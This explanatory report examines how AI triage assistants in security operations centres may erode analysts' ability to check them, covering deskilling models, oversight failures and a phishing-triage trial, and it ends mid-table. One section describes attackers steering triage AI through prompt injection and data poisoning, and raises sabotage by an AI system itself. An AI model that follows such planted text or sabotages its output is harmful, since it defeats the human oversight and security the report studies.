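# Security analysts who rely on AI assistants and the erosion of the skill to check them

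## What security analysts do and what AI assistants take over

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, investigates alerts from monitoring software, and responds to real attacks. Many SOCs now hand part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These models sort alerts, write up investigations and, in some products, close alerts with no person involved. They also make mistakes, and attackers can try to manipulate them, so organisations rely on human analysts to catch bad output. Most analysts learned to recognise bad output by doing the work themselves. If AI now does that work, experienced analysts could lose this skill and new ones could fail to develop it.

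*11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit MITRE, describes the security operations centre (SOC) as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Most SOCs divide their analysts into tiers. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), Tier 1 looks at new alerts, Tier 2 investigates the incidents that Tier 1 passes up, and Tier 3 hunts for hidden attackers and does forensic work. Tier 1 analysts are often junior, according to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025). The boundaries between tiers vary, and *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, puts threat hunting in Tier 2.

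This report covers three tasks. Alert triage means deciding which alerts are real threats and which the team can close. Threat analysis means studying attackers and their methods, then searching the organisation's own systems for traces of them. MITRE stresses that this takes combined knowledge of the adversary, the local technology and the business. Security code review means reading code for flaws an attacker could exploit. Developers or a separate application security team usually do this, though SOC engineers also write and check scripts and detection rules.

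Practitioners have begun using AI in all three. Almost all the practitioners who spoke to Thurner and colleagues found language models helpful for summarising the large number of threat reports that arrive each day. Some also used them to turn a plain-English question into a database query, which one chief information security officer liked because "I don't need any technical knowledge". Engineers used them to write scripts for devices they had never worked with, and one warned that "you must understand what's happening" before running a script on a customer's systems.

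### One alert, from alarm to closure

Suppose an accountant's account signs in from Lisbon at 9:02 and from Singapore at 9:47. No aeroplane covers that distance in 45 minutes, so the monitoring software raises an "impossible travel" alert. Software has already made some judgements by this point. *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (assafyatziv, 2022), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a system that compares both sessions with the user's normal devices, locations and activity, and suppresses the alert if both look ordinary.

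A Tier 1 analyst working by hand now has to choose between a few explanations, and Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* lists the main ones. The Singapore address may belong to a virtual private network (VPN) that routes the accountant's traffic through another country. The accountant may have flown to Singapore with a phone that stayed connected to the home network until the plane landed. Or someone may have stolen the password.

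The analyst looks up who owns the Singapore address. If it belongs to a VPN that the company approves, the analyst dismisses the alert and labels the address range so that it doesn't trigger more alerts. If not, the analyst compares the device, operating system and browser with the ones the accountant normally uses, and asks the accountant's manager about travel. The analyst also reviews what the account did after signing in. A mass download from the new location or a new rule forwarding the accountant's email to an outside address would strongly suggest a break-in. If the evidence points to a break-in, the analyst suspends the account and resets the password. Otherwise, the analyst closes the alert and writes down why.

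Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, had two doctoral students work as analysts in a university SOC for about 14 months. Analysts there spent most of their time on a typical ticket copying values from one browser tab to the next, and only a small part on the final judgement. The researchers therefore built an AI companion that performs the lookups, each of which depends on the previous one, and drafts the closing report, while the analyst still makes the decision.

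Commercial products divide the work between AI and people differently. Microsoft has a preview agent for risky sign-ins that, given the accountant's alert, would investigate the user, write a summary and recommend an action, which an administrator must approve. Another Microsoft preview product, the Security Alert Triage Agent, closes alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves only those it classifies as malicious open for a person. As of May 2026, its list of supported alerts does not include impossible travel. But one of the security chiefs interviewed by Thurner and colleagues, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language-model application to triage impossible-travel alerts. Dropzone AI, a company that sells AI analysts, has published a similar case with sign-ins from Louisiana and Denver less than ten minutes apart. Its agent traced the IP addresses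 to a mobile carrier and pulled 30 days of the user's address history before an analyst worked on the alert.

The judgements in the accountant's case move roughly as follows.

| Judgement | By hand | With an AI assistant | With an AI agent that closes alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which explanations are worth testing | Analyst | AI | AI |
| Which records to pull, and when to stop looking | Analyst | AI, unless the analyst asks for more | AI |
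| Whether the evidence fits an innocent explanation | Analyst | AI proposes, analyst accepts or rejects | AI |
| Whether to close the alert | Analyst | Analyst | AI, for anything it considers harmless |
| Whether to suspend the account | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst, for alerts the AI left open |

An analyst who uses an assistant still makes the final decision, but the assistant makes the choices that lead up to it. This matters most when the assistant leaves something out. Suppose its summary says that the Singapore address belongs to a phone company but doesn't mention the email-forwarding rule, because the AI never looked for one. Everything in the summary is true, so to catch the problem, the analyst has to think of a question that the summary gives no reason to ask.

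Some of the missing questions depend on local knowledge. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look the same. In the university SOC, the companion returned "uncertain" on 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of these came from a single pattern that looks odd in isolation but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. Banstola and colleagues describe this as a base rate "that lives in the analyst's head". Similarly, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez found in a 2015 laboratory study that knowledge of the specific network improved accuracy more than general expertise did, according to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023).

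### Why a missed attack costs more than a false alarm

A false positive is something harmless that the analyst or the AI mistakes for a threat, and a false negative is a real threat that either one mistakes for something harmless. Analysts spend most of their day on false positives. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack. At that rate, a tool that wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts produces about 100 false alarms for each real attack.

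Each false alarm takes little time to check, though. Analysts in the university SOC estimated 8 to 20 minutes for a routine ticket by hand. Ndichu and colleagues quote IBM's 2024 figure of $4.88 million for the average data breach. Most missed alerts will not lead to a breach of that size, but even a 1% chance of one means an expected loss of nearly $49,000, compared with a few minutes of an analyst's time. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed accordingly wanted language models to err towards raising alarms. The gap between the two errors narrows when the AI also acts on its own alarms. An administrator can undo a mistaken account lock the next day, but mistakenly cutting off a critical server can stop the business.

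A false positive goes to an analyst, who investigates and discovers the mistake, but a false negative closes the alert, so nobody has a reason to look again until the damage shows. An agent that closes supposed false alarms and forwards the rest therefore directs human attention to the less harmful kind of error and away from the more harmful kind. Microsoft's agent records an explanation for every alert it closes, so an analyst can review closures, but someone has to choose to do so. Overall accuracy is little help in deciding whether to review them, because if one alert in 10,000 were a real attack, an agent that closed everything would be right 99.99% of the time.

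Human triage was also imperfect before AI. Analysts who face a steady stream of pointless alerts skim by severity score or write rules that suppress whole categories, and Ndichu and colleagues warn that capable attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. A fair assessment of an AI assistant would compare its triage with that of a tired analyst on a night shift.

### Routine alerts as training

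Analysts have learned their job by working through those same pointless alerts. Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026) report in *Toss If Perishable* that SOCs rely heavily on on-the-job training because university courses seldom teach the problem-solving that investigations need. Techniques for picking the telling detail out of a log are hard to find in writing, and "skilled analysts learn them by doing the job". The university SOC deliberately trained its student analysts this way. They spent one to two years there, working 10 to 20 hours a week, mostly on Tier 1 triage.

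Juniors are supposed to learn from closing alerts like the accountant's, even though the cause is usually a VPN. They find out which addresses belong to the company, what normal sign-ins look like, and how long to investigate before stopping. After a few hundred alerts, they should be able to recognize a strange one. But this apprenticeship may never have worked very well. Juniors mostly follow playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures for each type of incident, and Hahn and colleagues found that these can be rigid enough to discourage reasoning. Some analysts never get beyond them, stagnate and leave. Juniors might learn more if an AI took over the playbook steps and they spent the time on harder cases.

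Managers at the university SOC let only experienced analysts use the companion, all with at least six months in the job, to reduce the chance that wrong output would go unnoticed. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on a supply of analysts who learned triage before they got the tool.

### Four problems that go by the name of over-reliance

Practitioners tend to speak of "over-reliance" in general. Thurner and colleagues collected human factors under that heading, including lack of expertise, time pressure, growing trust, and constant use that erodes the ability to check independently. These are at least four separate problems, and telling them apart requires the idea of checking skill, which is a person's ability to detect a given kind of error without help from the AI under review.

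Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it failed to flag, while using it. This can happen even when an analyst's checking skill is fully intact. To detect it, researchers can give one group of analysts a set of alerts with an assistant that is sometimes wrong, and a comparable group the same alerts with no assistant. If the unaided group catches attacks that the aided group misses, the advice caused the errors. One manager said this might start when people see the tool work and skip a review because skipping is easier, "and then they skip it again and again".

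Analysts can also lose track of the current situation. Someone who has approved thirty summaries during a shift may not have noticed that four of them concerned the same department. The test for this is to interrupt a shift, hide the screens, and ask the analyst which accounts look suspicious and what has changed in the past hour. Performance should recover once the analyst has the raw records and some time to read them, because the analyst lacked only knowledge of the current situation.

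Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. To show it, researchers need to test the same people at least twice, before they start using AI and again months later, both times without the assistant and on fresh cases of equal difficulty. They also need a comparison group that kept working by hand, since attackers and tools change in the meantime. A worse score alone doesn't prove deskilling, because an analyst who has come to want more evidence before raising an alarm will also miss more attacks. Some skills may fade faster than others. Practitioners told Hahn and colleagues that knowledge of particular tools "perishes" without use, while the core of investigative reasoning persists. If they are right, analysts would lose query-writing first. But these are experienced people's beliefs about themselves, and the study did not measure skill loss.

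Juniors who never develop the skill show no such decline, because they had no ability to lose. Repeated tests of one junior would show flat or even slowly improving scores. A more revealing test would compare newcomers who trained with AI to newcomers who trained without it, with both groups working unaided after the same number of months in the job. One analyst feared, but had not seen, a SOC that "raises a generation that relies on it" and cannot function when the AI is gone.

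A better screen layout might reduce automation bias, but it will not help an analyst who cannot recognise a malicious forwarding rule.

### Honest errors and sabotage

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that misread real evidence. The agent was examining a successful email login from an address inside the organisation's network. It found seven logins for the same account within three minutes and concluded, with 95% confidence, that this was an attack. A second agent, assigned to argue against the first, pointed out that the records contained no failed logins and nothing from outside the network, a pattern consistent with a mail program reconnecting. The system then correctly reversed its verdict. Other errors can be harder to spot. The university SOC's companion once invented a suspicious web address that appeared in none of its evidence, and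 an analyst caught the error only by asking where the address had come from.

Sabotage is deliberate harm done through an AI system's output, either by an attacker who has compromised the system or, conceivably, by the system itself. Attackers can use prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the model will read, or data poisoning, corrupting the data it learns from. Thurner and colleagues left both off their list of risks for discussion, but many practitioners raised them. Triage is hard to defend because the attacker wrote some of the evidence, such as email text, file names and the label a browser sends at sign-in.

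An attacker can choose which case to target and when, whereas honest errors occur without anyone choosing them. In the accountant's case, a patient attacker would wait until the accountant really was in Singapore, sign in from there, and plant text that nudges the AI towards "legitimate travel".

Random spot checks are much more likely to catch a recurring honest error than an attacker who needs only one wrong closure. Suppose a SOC rechecks a random 5% of the alerts that its agent closes, and the recheck never fails. If an honest error recurs in 100 closed alerts, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The attacker gets past the check 95% of the time.

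In practice, an assistant's ordinary errors overlap with those an attacker causes, since an attacker who discovers that a model routinely treats mobile-carrier addresses as safe can exploit that weakness without tampering with anything. Accuracy on ordinary alerts is therefore a poor guide to how a SOC would fare against someone who has studied its AI. It may also be a poor guide to how well the analysts would catch the resulting mistakes. Analysts can learn an assistant's usual mistakes through repetition, but a planted mistake may appear only once, in a case the attacker picked because it looks routine.

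## Why reliable assistants could weaken the people who check them

A better assistant gives analysts fewer mistakes to learn from. Long before language models, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a similar worry about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Engineers had automated whatever they could, leaving operators mainly to watch the automation and take over when something went wrong. But the routine work had also kept the operators in practice. They usually have to take over when the process is already malfunctioning, which requires more skill than usual, and their skills have weakened from lack of practice.

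### What Bainbridge observed and what Bainbridge predicted

Bainbridge did not measure skill loss in this five-page paper, but some of the argument rests on studies. Experienced operators could move a plant to a new setting smoothly and in a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot the target and swung back and forth around it. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Bainbridge also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process back to manual.

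Bainbridge cites no study in the paper for the claim that unused skills deteriorate. For mental skills, she asks readers to consider a subject they passed an exam in at school and have not thought about since. She then deduces that a formerly experienced operator who has only monitored for years "may now be an inexperienced one". She is more tentative about newcomers, reporting "some concern" that automated plants were relying on skills of former manual operators that the next generation could not be expected to have. She also uses "perhaps" to introduce her best-known line, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

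In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarised their earlier analysis of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. More automation went with better routine performance and a lower workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall harder. Few of the 18 studies involved real operators doing complex work, and when Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested professional crews in a nuclear plant simulator, they found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues object that a plant valve failed in the simulator while the assistance system kept working. They concede that the effect's relevance to complex real-world work remains an open question.

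Even if the lumberjack effect were well established, it would provide little evidence about deskilling. Its proposed cause is that people lose track of the current situation, and an analyst can catch up by reading the raw records. Bainbridge's prediction about skill requires a different test and a way to score it.

### Telling lost skill from caution

Suppose a SOC tests an analyst, without AI, on 100 malicious and 100 harmless alerts. The hit rate is the share of malicious alerts the analyst flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones flagged. Both rates depend on how well the analyst can tell malicious alerts from harmless ones (sensitivity) and how suspicious an alert must look before the analyst flags it (the response threshold). An analyst who lowers the threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms, with no change in skill.

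The usual measure of sensitivity is d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.2) is −0.84. An analyst who flags 90% of the malicious alerts and 20% of the harmless ones has a d' of 1.28 + 0.84, or 2.12. Malicious alerts look, on average, about two standard deviations more suspicious to this analyst than harmless ones. An analyst with a d' of zero cannot tell them apart.

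Now suppose two analysts both start with that score, work with an AI assistant for a year, and take a fresh test without it.

| | Malicious alerts flagged | Harmless alerts flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both analysts, first test | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 2.12 |
| Analyst A, a year later | 70 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 2.17 |
| Analyst B, a year later | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.37 |

Both analysts now miss 30 attacks where they used to miss 10. Analyst A has only become less inclined to escalate, and a manager could probably fix that by asking for more escalations. Analyst B has lost some of the ability to recognise an attack and would need practice to regain it.

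*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) shows why the distinction matters in practice, using the example of factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually their threshold has moved, and the remedies for that would fail if they had lost sensitivity instead. The sensitivity measure is independent of the threshold only if the suspiciousness of malicious and harmless cases follows two bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal widths is particularly doubtful. Security researchers have used the measure anyway, for example in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, which scored people's judgements of 40 emails with phishing emails as the cases to catch.

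A reliable assistant could move the threshold by making errors rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling items missed a larger share of targets, and raised fewer false alarms, when targets were less common. In one experiment they missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of items, and pooling more people's judgements didn't lower that miss rate. Attacks would make up far less than 10% of the alerts that analysts review after an AI agent has closed them.

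Reviewers can also put in less effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, because reviewers spend nearly all their time confirming correct output. An employer might rationally prefer a worse AI that keeps reviewers alert. A skilled analyst who doesn't bother to check the AI's output would still pass a test without AI, so neither of these problems is deskilling.

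### Why a better checker makes skill worth less

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) puts the argument that automation causes deskilling in mathematical terms. It models an organisation that must catch a particular kind of error with the help of an automated checker that sometimes becomes unavailable. In a SOC, the error would be an attack among the alerts, and the checker would be the AI that assesses them. One author is an economist at Texas A&M University, and the other works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

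The organisation has three sources of evidence: what anyone could notice without special training, what trained people can notice, and what the checker finds. If these sources are independent, their contributions add up in units of d' squared:

d'² = baseline + human capability + checker

Gan and Gan set the baseline at 0.25, so people without the relevant training have a d' of 0.5. They also hold the false-alarm rate at 5%, which puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average harmless case. The share of errors caught is then the share of a standard normal curve below d' − 1.645. Untrained people with no checker therefore catch 12.6% of errors.

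The following figures, calculated from the formula, show how much it is worth to raise human capability from 2 to 3 with no checker, with the weakest checker in the paper (which contributes 2.25), and with the strongest (which contributes 16).

| | Errors caught, capability 2 | Errors caught, capability 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 points |
| Weakest checker | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
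| Strongest checker | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

The unit of skill is the same in each row and presumably costs the same to maintain, but with the strongest checker it has hardly any errors left to catch. A manager who looks only at normal operation would have trouble justifying the training budget.

The managers in the model plan ahead, knowing that the checker will sometimes fail, that skill fades by 15% per period without upkeep, and that rebuilding it takes time. They can maintain skill through training or by having people practise by hand on work that the automation would do faster. They stop investing when another unit of skill costs more than the harm it would prevent, including harm in future outages. Gan and Gan then compare three organisations that differ only in their checker, after each has gone a long time without an outage.

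| | Weakest checker | Intermediate checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human capability | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught, checker working | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught after ten periods without it | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors on a normal day instead of 86.8%, but on the day the checker fails it catches 21.5% instead of 75.0%. That is not far above the 12.6% that untrained people would catch. Most of the gap closes within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining immediately.

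These results come from a simulation whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a SOC or anywhere else. A "period" has no fixed length, so ten of them could be ten days or ten years. The simulated checker is unavailable 20% of the time, and each outage has an 88% chance of continuing into the next period, so the average outage lasts about eight periods. A commercial security product would presumably be down much less, but that doesn't make the result milder, because managers who weigh expected losses have less reason to maintain skill for rarer outages.

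The model adds to Bainbridge a reason why skill can fade without anyone being careless. Managers who foresee the loss and bear all the harm from missed errors still let practice lapse, and those who bear only part of the harm let it lapse further. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps a capability of 0.57, compared with 2.46 for one that bears all of it. When the checker first fails, the first organisation catches 23% of errors and the second catches 50%. Many SOCs probably bear only part of the harm from a breach, since customers whose data leaks bear some of it.

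### How much skill a fallback needs

A SOC could decide in advance that its analysts must catch 90% of attacks without the AI, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The required sensitivity follows from the definition:

d' = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.926

Squaring this gives 8.56. Untrained people supply 0.25 of it and there is no checker to add to that, so trained skill has to provide the other 8.31. That is about 3.4 times as much trained skill as the organisation with the intermediate checker has, and about 17 times as much as the one with the strongest checker. The requirement rises quickly with stricter targets, and catching 99% would take 15.5 from trained skill.

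Accepting more false alarms lowers the capability a checker needs. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, catching 90% of errors takes a capability of 4.26, about half of what it takes at 5%. With no additional training, the organisation with the strongest checker would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5%. But a SOC would have to spend much more time on false alarms. With 10,000 harmless alerts a day, going from 5% to 20% means 1,500 more false alarms. Even at eight minutes each, the low end of what analysts in the university SOC estimated for a routine ticket, these would take 200 extra working hours every day.

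The SOC also has to hold on to its skill until help arrives. Gan and Gan work through a separate example in which staff lose 10% of their capability each period and training that starts when the outage begins first helps four periods later. The target is a capability of 1. Staff who start at exactly 1 meet it on the first day, but then fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before the new training takes effect. To still have 1 at the fourth decision, they must start with

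1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

or 37% more than the target. A SOC that wanted to catch 90% of attacks throughout such an outage would need 8.31 × 1.372, or about 11.4. The 10% loss rate is hypothetical too, and so is the delay, but security teams may well face long delays. The university SOC required at least six months in the job before it let analysts use its AI companion. If juniors need six monthly periods to become useful, and skill fades by 10% a month, the multiplier is 1/0.9⁵, or about 1.69.

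The buffer can be smaller for several reasons. Trainees already partway through their training count towards it when they finish. Analysts who work by hand during the outage may keep up their skill, and an outage that ends early needs cover only while it lasts. Hiring and training that start only after the AI fails cannot help with decisions that come before the new people are ready.

### When skill and tools reinforce each other

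The result depends on skill and checker being substitutes, so that more of one makes the other less useful. In Gan and Gan's model, this holds whenever the false-alarm rate is above 2.28%. Below that, they can be complements. Under a very strict limit on false alarms, most errors fall well short of the threshold for being flagged, and evidence from either source brings them closer to it, where further evidence makes more difference. For a barely trained analyst with a capability of 0.25, working at a 1% false-alarm rate, the formula implies that one more unit of capability raises the share of errors caught by about 8.3 percentage points without a checker and about 9.3 points with a weak checker that contributes one unit of its own.

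This exception applies only where people and the checker together catch fewer than half of the errors. Frequent false alarms alone are not enough, though they are a serious problem in security work, where even a 1% false-alarm rate overwhelms the team when only one alert in 10,000 is an attack. If the working checker, helped only by what untrained people notice, already catches at least half of the errors, people and the checker are substitutes at any false-alarm rate. The argument is therefore about SOCs with excellent AI, and those with mediocre AI may have good reason to train their analysts better.

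The equation may also be wrong for a given tool, because it treats human and machine evidence as independent. An analyst who reads only the AI's summary of the accountant's sign-in has little evidence of their own, and will share any mistake caused by a record the AI never pulled. The pair would then catch less than the equation predicts, even on a normal day. Software that instead fetches the raw records quickly and leaves the interpretation to the analyst might make an expert more valuable, since an expert can do more with those records.

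The effect also depends on whether people contribute anything while the AI is working. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose workers are less productive than its AI and at first matter only as a fallback. The model separates how good the AI's output is when it works from how often it works. Gan and Gan point out that in such a setting, better output from a working AI would not by itself make human expertise less valuable, because that expertise was not helping in normal operation. Greater reliability still would, because the fallback would be less necessary. An analyst who reviews every AI recommendation is closer to the setting Gan and Gan describe, while one who never sees the alerts an agent closes is closer to that of Singh and colleagues.

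Singh and colleagues also find that a firm may do best to involve its workers most when the system is moderately reliable. Workers in their model learn most from a system that mostly works and sometimes fails. If workers can change jobs, the firm has another reason to involve them, since people prefer jobs that build skills they can use elsewhere. But this reason favours involving the more skilled workers, whereas a firm that cares only about its fallback would involve the least skilled most. A SOC that used interesting manual work to retain its senior analysts could therefore neglect its juniors.

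All of this leaves open what people learn from looking at AI output that is correct. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), the base model assumes that they learn nothing from it. Skill grows only through cases that a person works on and the AI gets wrong, and fades in proportion to the cases left entirely to the AI. Setting growth equal to loss gives the share of cases that people must work on to stay as skilled as they are:

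share = rate of loss / (rate of learning × AI failure rate + rate of loss)

As the failure rate approaches zero, the share of work that the AI can't safely take over approaches 100%. With the paper's calibration, that share is 75% for software development and audit and 92% for radiology. Halving the AI's failure rate, with everything else unchanged, raises the software figure to about 86%, so each improvement in the AI leaves less work that it can safely take over. If checking a correct answer teaches half as much as catching a wrong one, the radiology figure drops from 92% to 67%. For alert triage, the base assumption about how much people learn from correct answers looks too pessimistic. Juniors are supposed to learn what normal sign-ins look like from the harmless alerts, and an assistant that labels these correctly doesn't stop them from looking, though whether they do look is an empirical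 question.

### If nobody notices the failure

Gan and Gan measure recovery from the point when the organisation knows that the checker is gone. That is why the organisation with the strongest checker recovers from 21.5% to 36.2% after one period and to 62.6% after five. If the checker fails without anyone noticing, for instance because attackers switch to a technique it was never tested on, nobody starts retraining and the 21.5% does not improve. It could well be lower, since analysts who take "no threat found" as evidence will clear some alerts they would have found suspicious on their own.

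This matters for security teams because their main worry is an AI that keeps working but gives the wrong answer. An attacker who has manipulated a triage agent has good reason to keep it appearing to work normally. The 21.5% figure is therefore closer to an upper bound than a forecast for a SOC in that position, if it has let its skills decline as far as the managers in the model do. Gan and Gan leave automation bias and adversaries out of the model, although they suggest tests that could expose a silent failure.

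Bainbridge had the same concern about industrial plants. Automatic control can compensate for a developing fault so well that no trend shows until the process is beyond control, so she concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising AI agents, gives this advice some support. Participants actively tested and inspected the agents' work, but they missed silent defects because their checks could not have revealed them, and sometimes because they misread the results. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. Visible failures could get them to look harder, though not always for long. The study covered a single experience of oversight, so it cannot show whether participants had lost any skill, but it suggests that people with their skills intact would also miss silent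 failures.

### Lower costs and a weaker fallback

The strongest checker is still worth buying. During outages, the organisation that has it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest checker, but outages take up only a fifth of the time. Averaged over working periods and outages, it misses 8.8%, compared with 15.0%. Starting from equal skill, the total cost of training, practice and missed errors per period (in arbitrary units) is 1.835 with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the intermediate one and 0.701 with the strongest.

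Gan and Gan then require each organisation to keep enough skill to catch at least half of the errors whenever the checker might fail. This adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the managers were already keeping that much skill. With the strongest checker it adds 0.106, about 15%, bringing the total to 0.807, still a third less than the intermediate checker costs. So on these numbers a SOC should buy the better AI and spend some of the savings on keeping its analysts in practice. But ordinary budgeting would not prompt it to do so, because spending on practice lowers expected performance per dollar in every year without a serious failure.

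Average uptime is a poor guide to how much practice to keep, because the length of outages also matters. In the model, when the checker is down 20% of the time, the value of a first unit of skill is 2.46 if outages occur independently in each period. If outages come in long stretches, the value is 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. The managers then have less reason to build skill beforehand and more reason to rebuild it once the checker fails, which can leave analysts less prepared on the first day of an outage.

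Attackers could make the first day of an outage matter more than the average. The cost calculation assumes that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker is working. But someone who knows that a SOC's AI is down, or who has taken it down, can choose to attack then, and the 8.8% average miss rate doesn't protect against this. A fixed minimum works better because it applies on whichever day the outage begins, though it covers only the kinds of attack the SOC considered when setting it.

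### Doing without human reserves

A SOC can fall back on more than people. In the model, any evidence that survives the outage reduces the skill required of analysts. Catching 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate takes evidence totaling 8.56. If a SOC has a second checker as good as the intermediate one, the checker supplies 6.25 and untrained people supply 0.25, which leaves 2.06 for trained analysts to supply. A second checker as good as the strongest one would supply 16, so the SOC would need no trained reserve.

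But the second checker has to fail independently of the first. Two language models could both misclassify an email as harmless because of the same planted text, and an outage at one vendor could take down two products that run on the same model. A simpler, less capable tool may be a better backup because planted text cannot influence it. One example is a fixed rule that flags any new email forwarding set up after an unusual sign-in.

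The other way to manage without skilled people is to wait. Bainbridge thought the straightforward answer for a plant that is simple and cheap to shut down was to do so automatically. The hard problem was a process that someone has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. Security work includes both. A SOC that loses its AI overnight can lock the accountant's account and investigate the Singapore sign-in in the morning, which inconveniences only the accountant. It can't take a payment server offline if the business needs it all night, and leaving that alert until morning gives a real intruder several more hours inside.

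## Trials of security analysts working with AI

Trials of AI in security work usually compare people who have the AI with people who don't, and report which group was faster and more accurate. Measuring how well people check the AI also requires cases where it is wrong, and most trials contain few or none. The main exception is described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which covers a test of a Microsoft agent that classifies emails employees have reported as suspicious. An earlier Microsoft trial (Edelman, Bono and others, 2024) tested Copilot for Security, an assistant that answers analysts' questions. Bono cites it as evidence that such assistants make security work faster and more accurate.

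### How the phishing trial worked

Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each 25 emails to sort. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of the 93 malicious and 82 harmless. For each email, analysts could open a folder with screenshots, the full text, a list of links and safe copies of any attachments. They then labelled the email malicious or non-malicious and could not return to it.

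Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation, with the emails flagged as malicious first. The 59 in the "blind" group saw their emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts, explanations or any mention of AI.

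The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. To create a false negative, Bono took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to non-malicious, and attached an explanation that the agent had written for a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, came with the explanation for a real one. Each analyst's 25 emails included one false negative and one false positive, a harmless email marked malicious. The agent's verdicts on the other 23 were correct.

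The agent was therefore right about four of the five emails it called malicious and 19 of the 20 it called harmless. Bono told the aware group these accuracy rates, 80% and 95%. The agent also caught four of the five malicious emails in each queue, and Bono writes that this 80% recall is close to what Microsoft measures on large random samples.

Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one point for each harmless one. Bono ranked them on accuracy and speed combined, and paid the top tenth $85 and most of the others $35.

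### What the gains measure

Bono's main results are that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, and that their F1 score rose by 77%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged emails that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious emails that analysts flag.

Bono calculated both results as if analysts reviewed only the emails the agent flagged as malicious and the agent closed the rest. The aware group reviewed all 25 emails, but Bono combined their answers on the flagged ones with the agent's verdicts on the others. About 83% of the productivity gain came from the shorter queue, and 17% from showing analysts the verdicts and explanations.

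The two headline figures also assume that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case with the original 93 emails. Analysts then never see a harmless email that they could wrongly flag, so precision is automatically 100%. If the agent has the 80% precision and recall that Microsoft typically measures, the productivity gain falls to a factor of 5.0 and the F1 gain to 48%. Recall is then 70%, compared with 79% in the control group, though the difference is not statistically significant once Bono adjusts for experience. If, in addition, 20% of reported emails are malicious instead of 12%, the productivity gain falls to a factor of 3.1.

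These are still large gains, but threats found per minute is an odd measure of protection. Bono's formula includes how often the agent's malicious verdicts are right, but not how many threats the agent mistakenly closes. An agent that flagged only the most obvious phishing emails and closed everything else would score very well.

### When the agent called a malicious email harmless

Bono also compared how the aware and control groups handled each kind of email across the whole queue.

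| | With the agent | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the agent said so: analyst flagged it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, and the agent said so: analyst cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, but the agent called it malicious: analyst flagged it | 54% | 48% |
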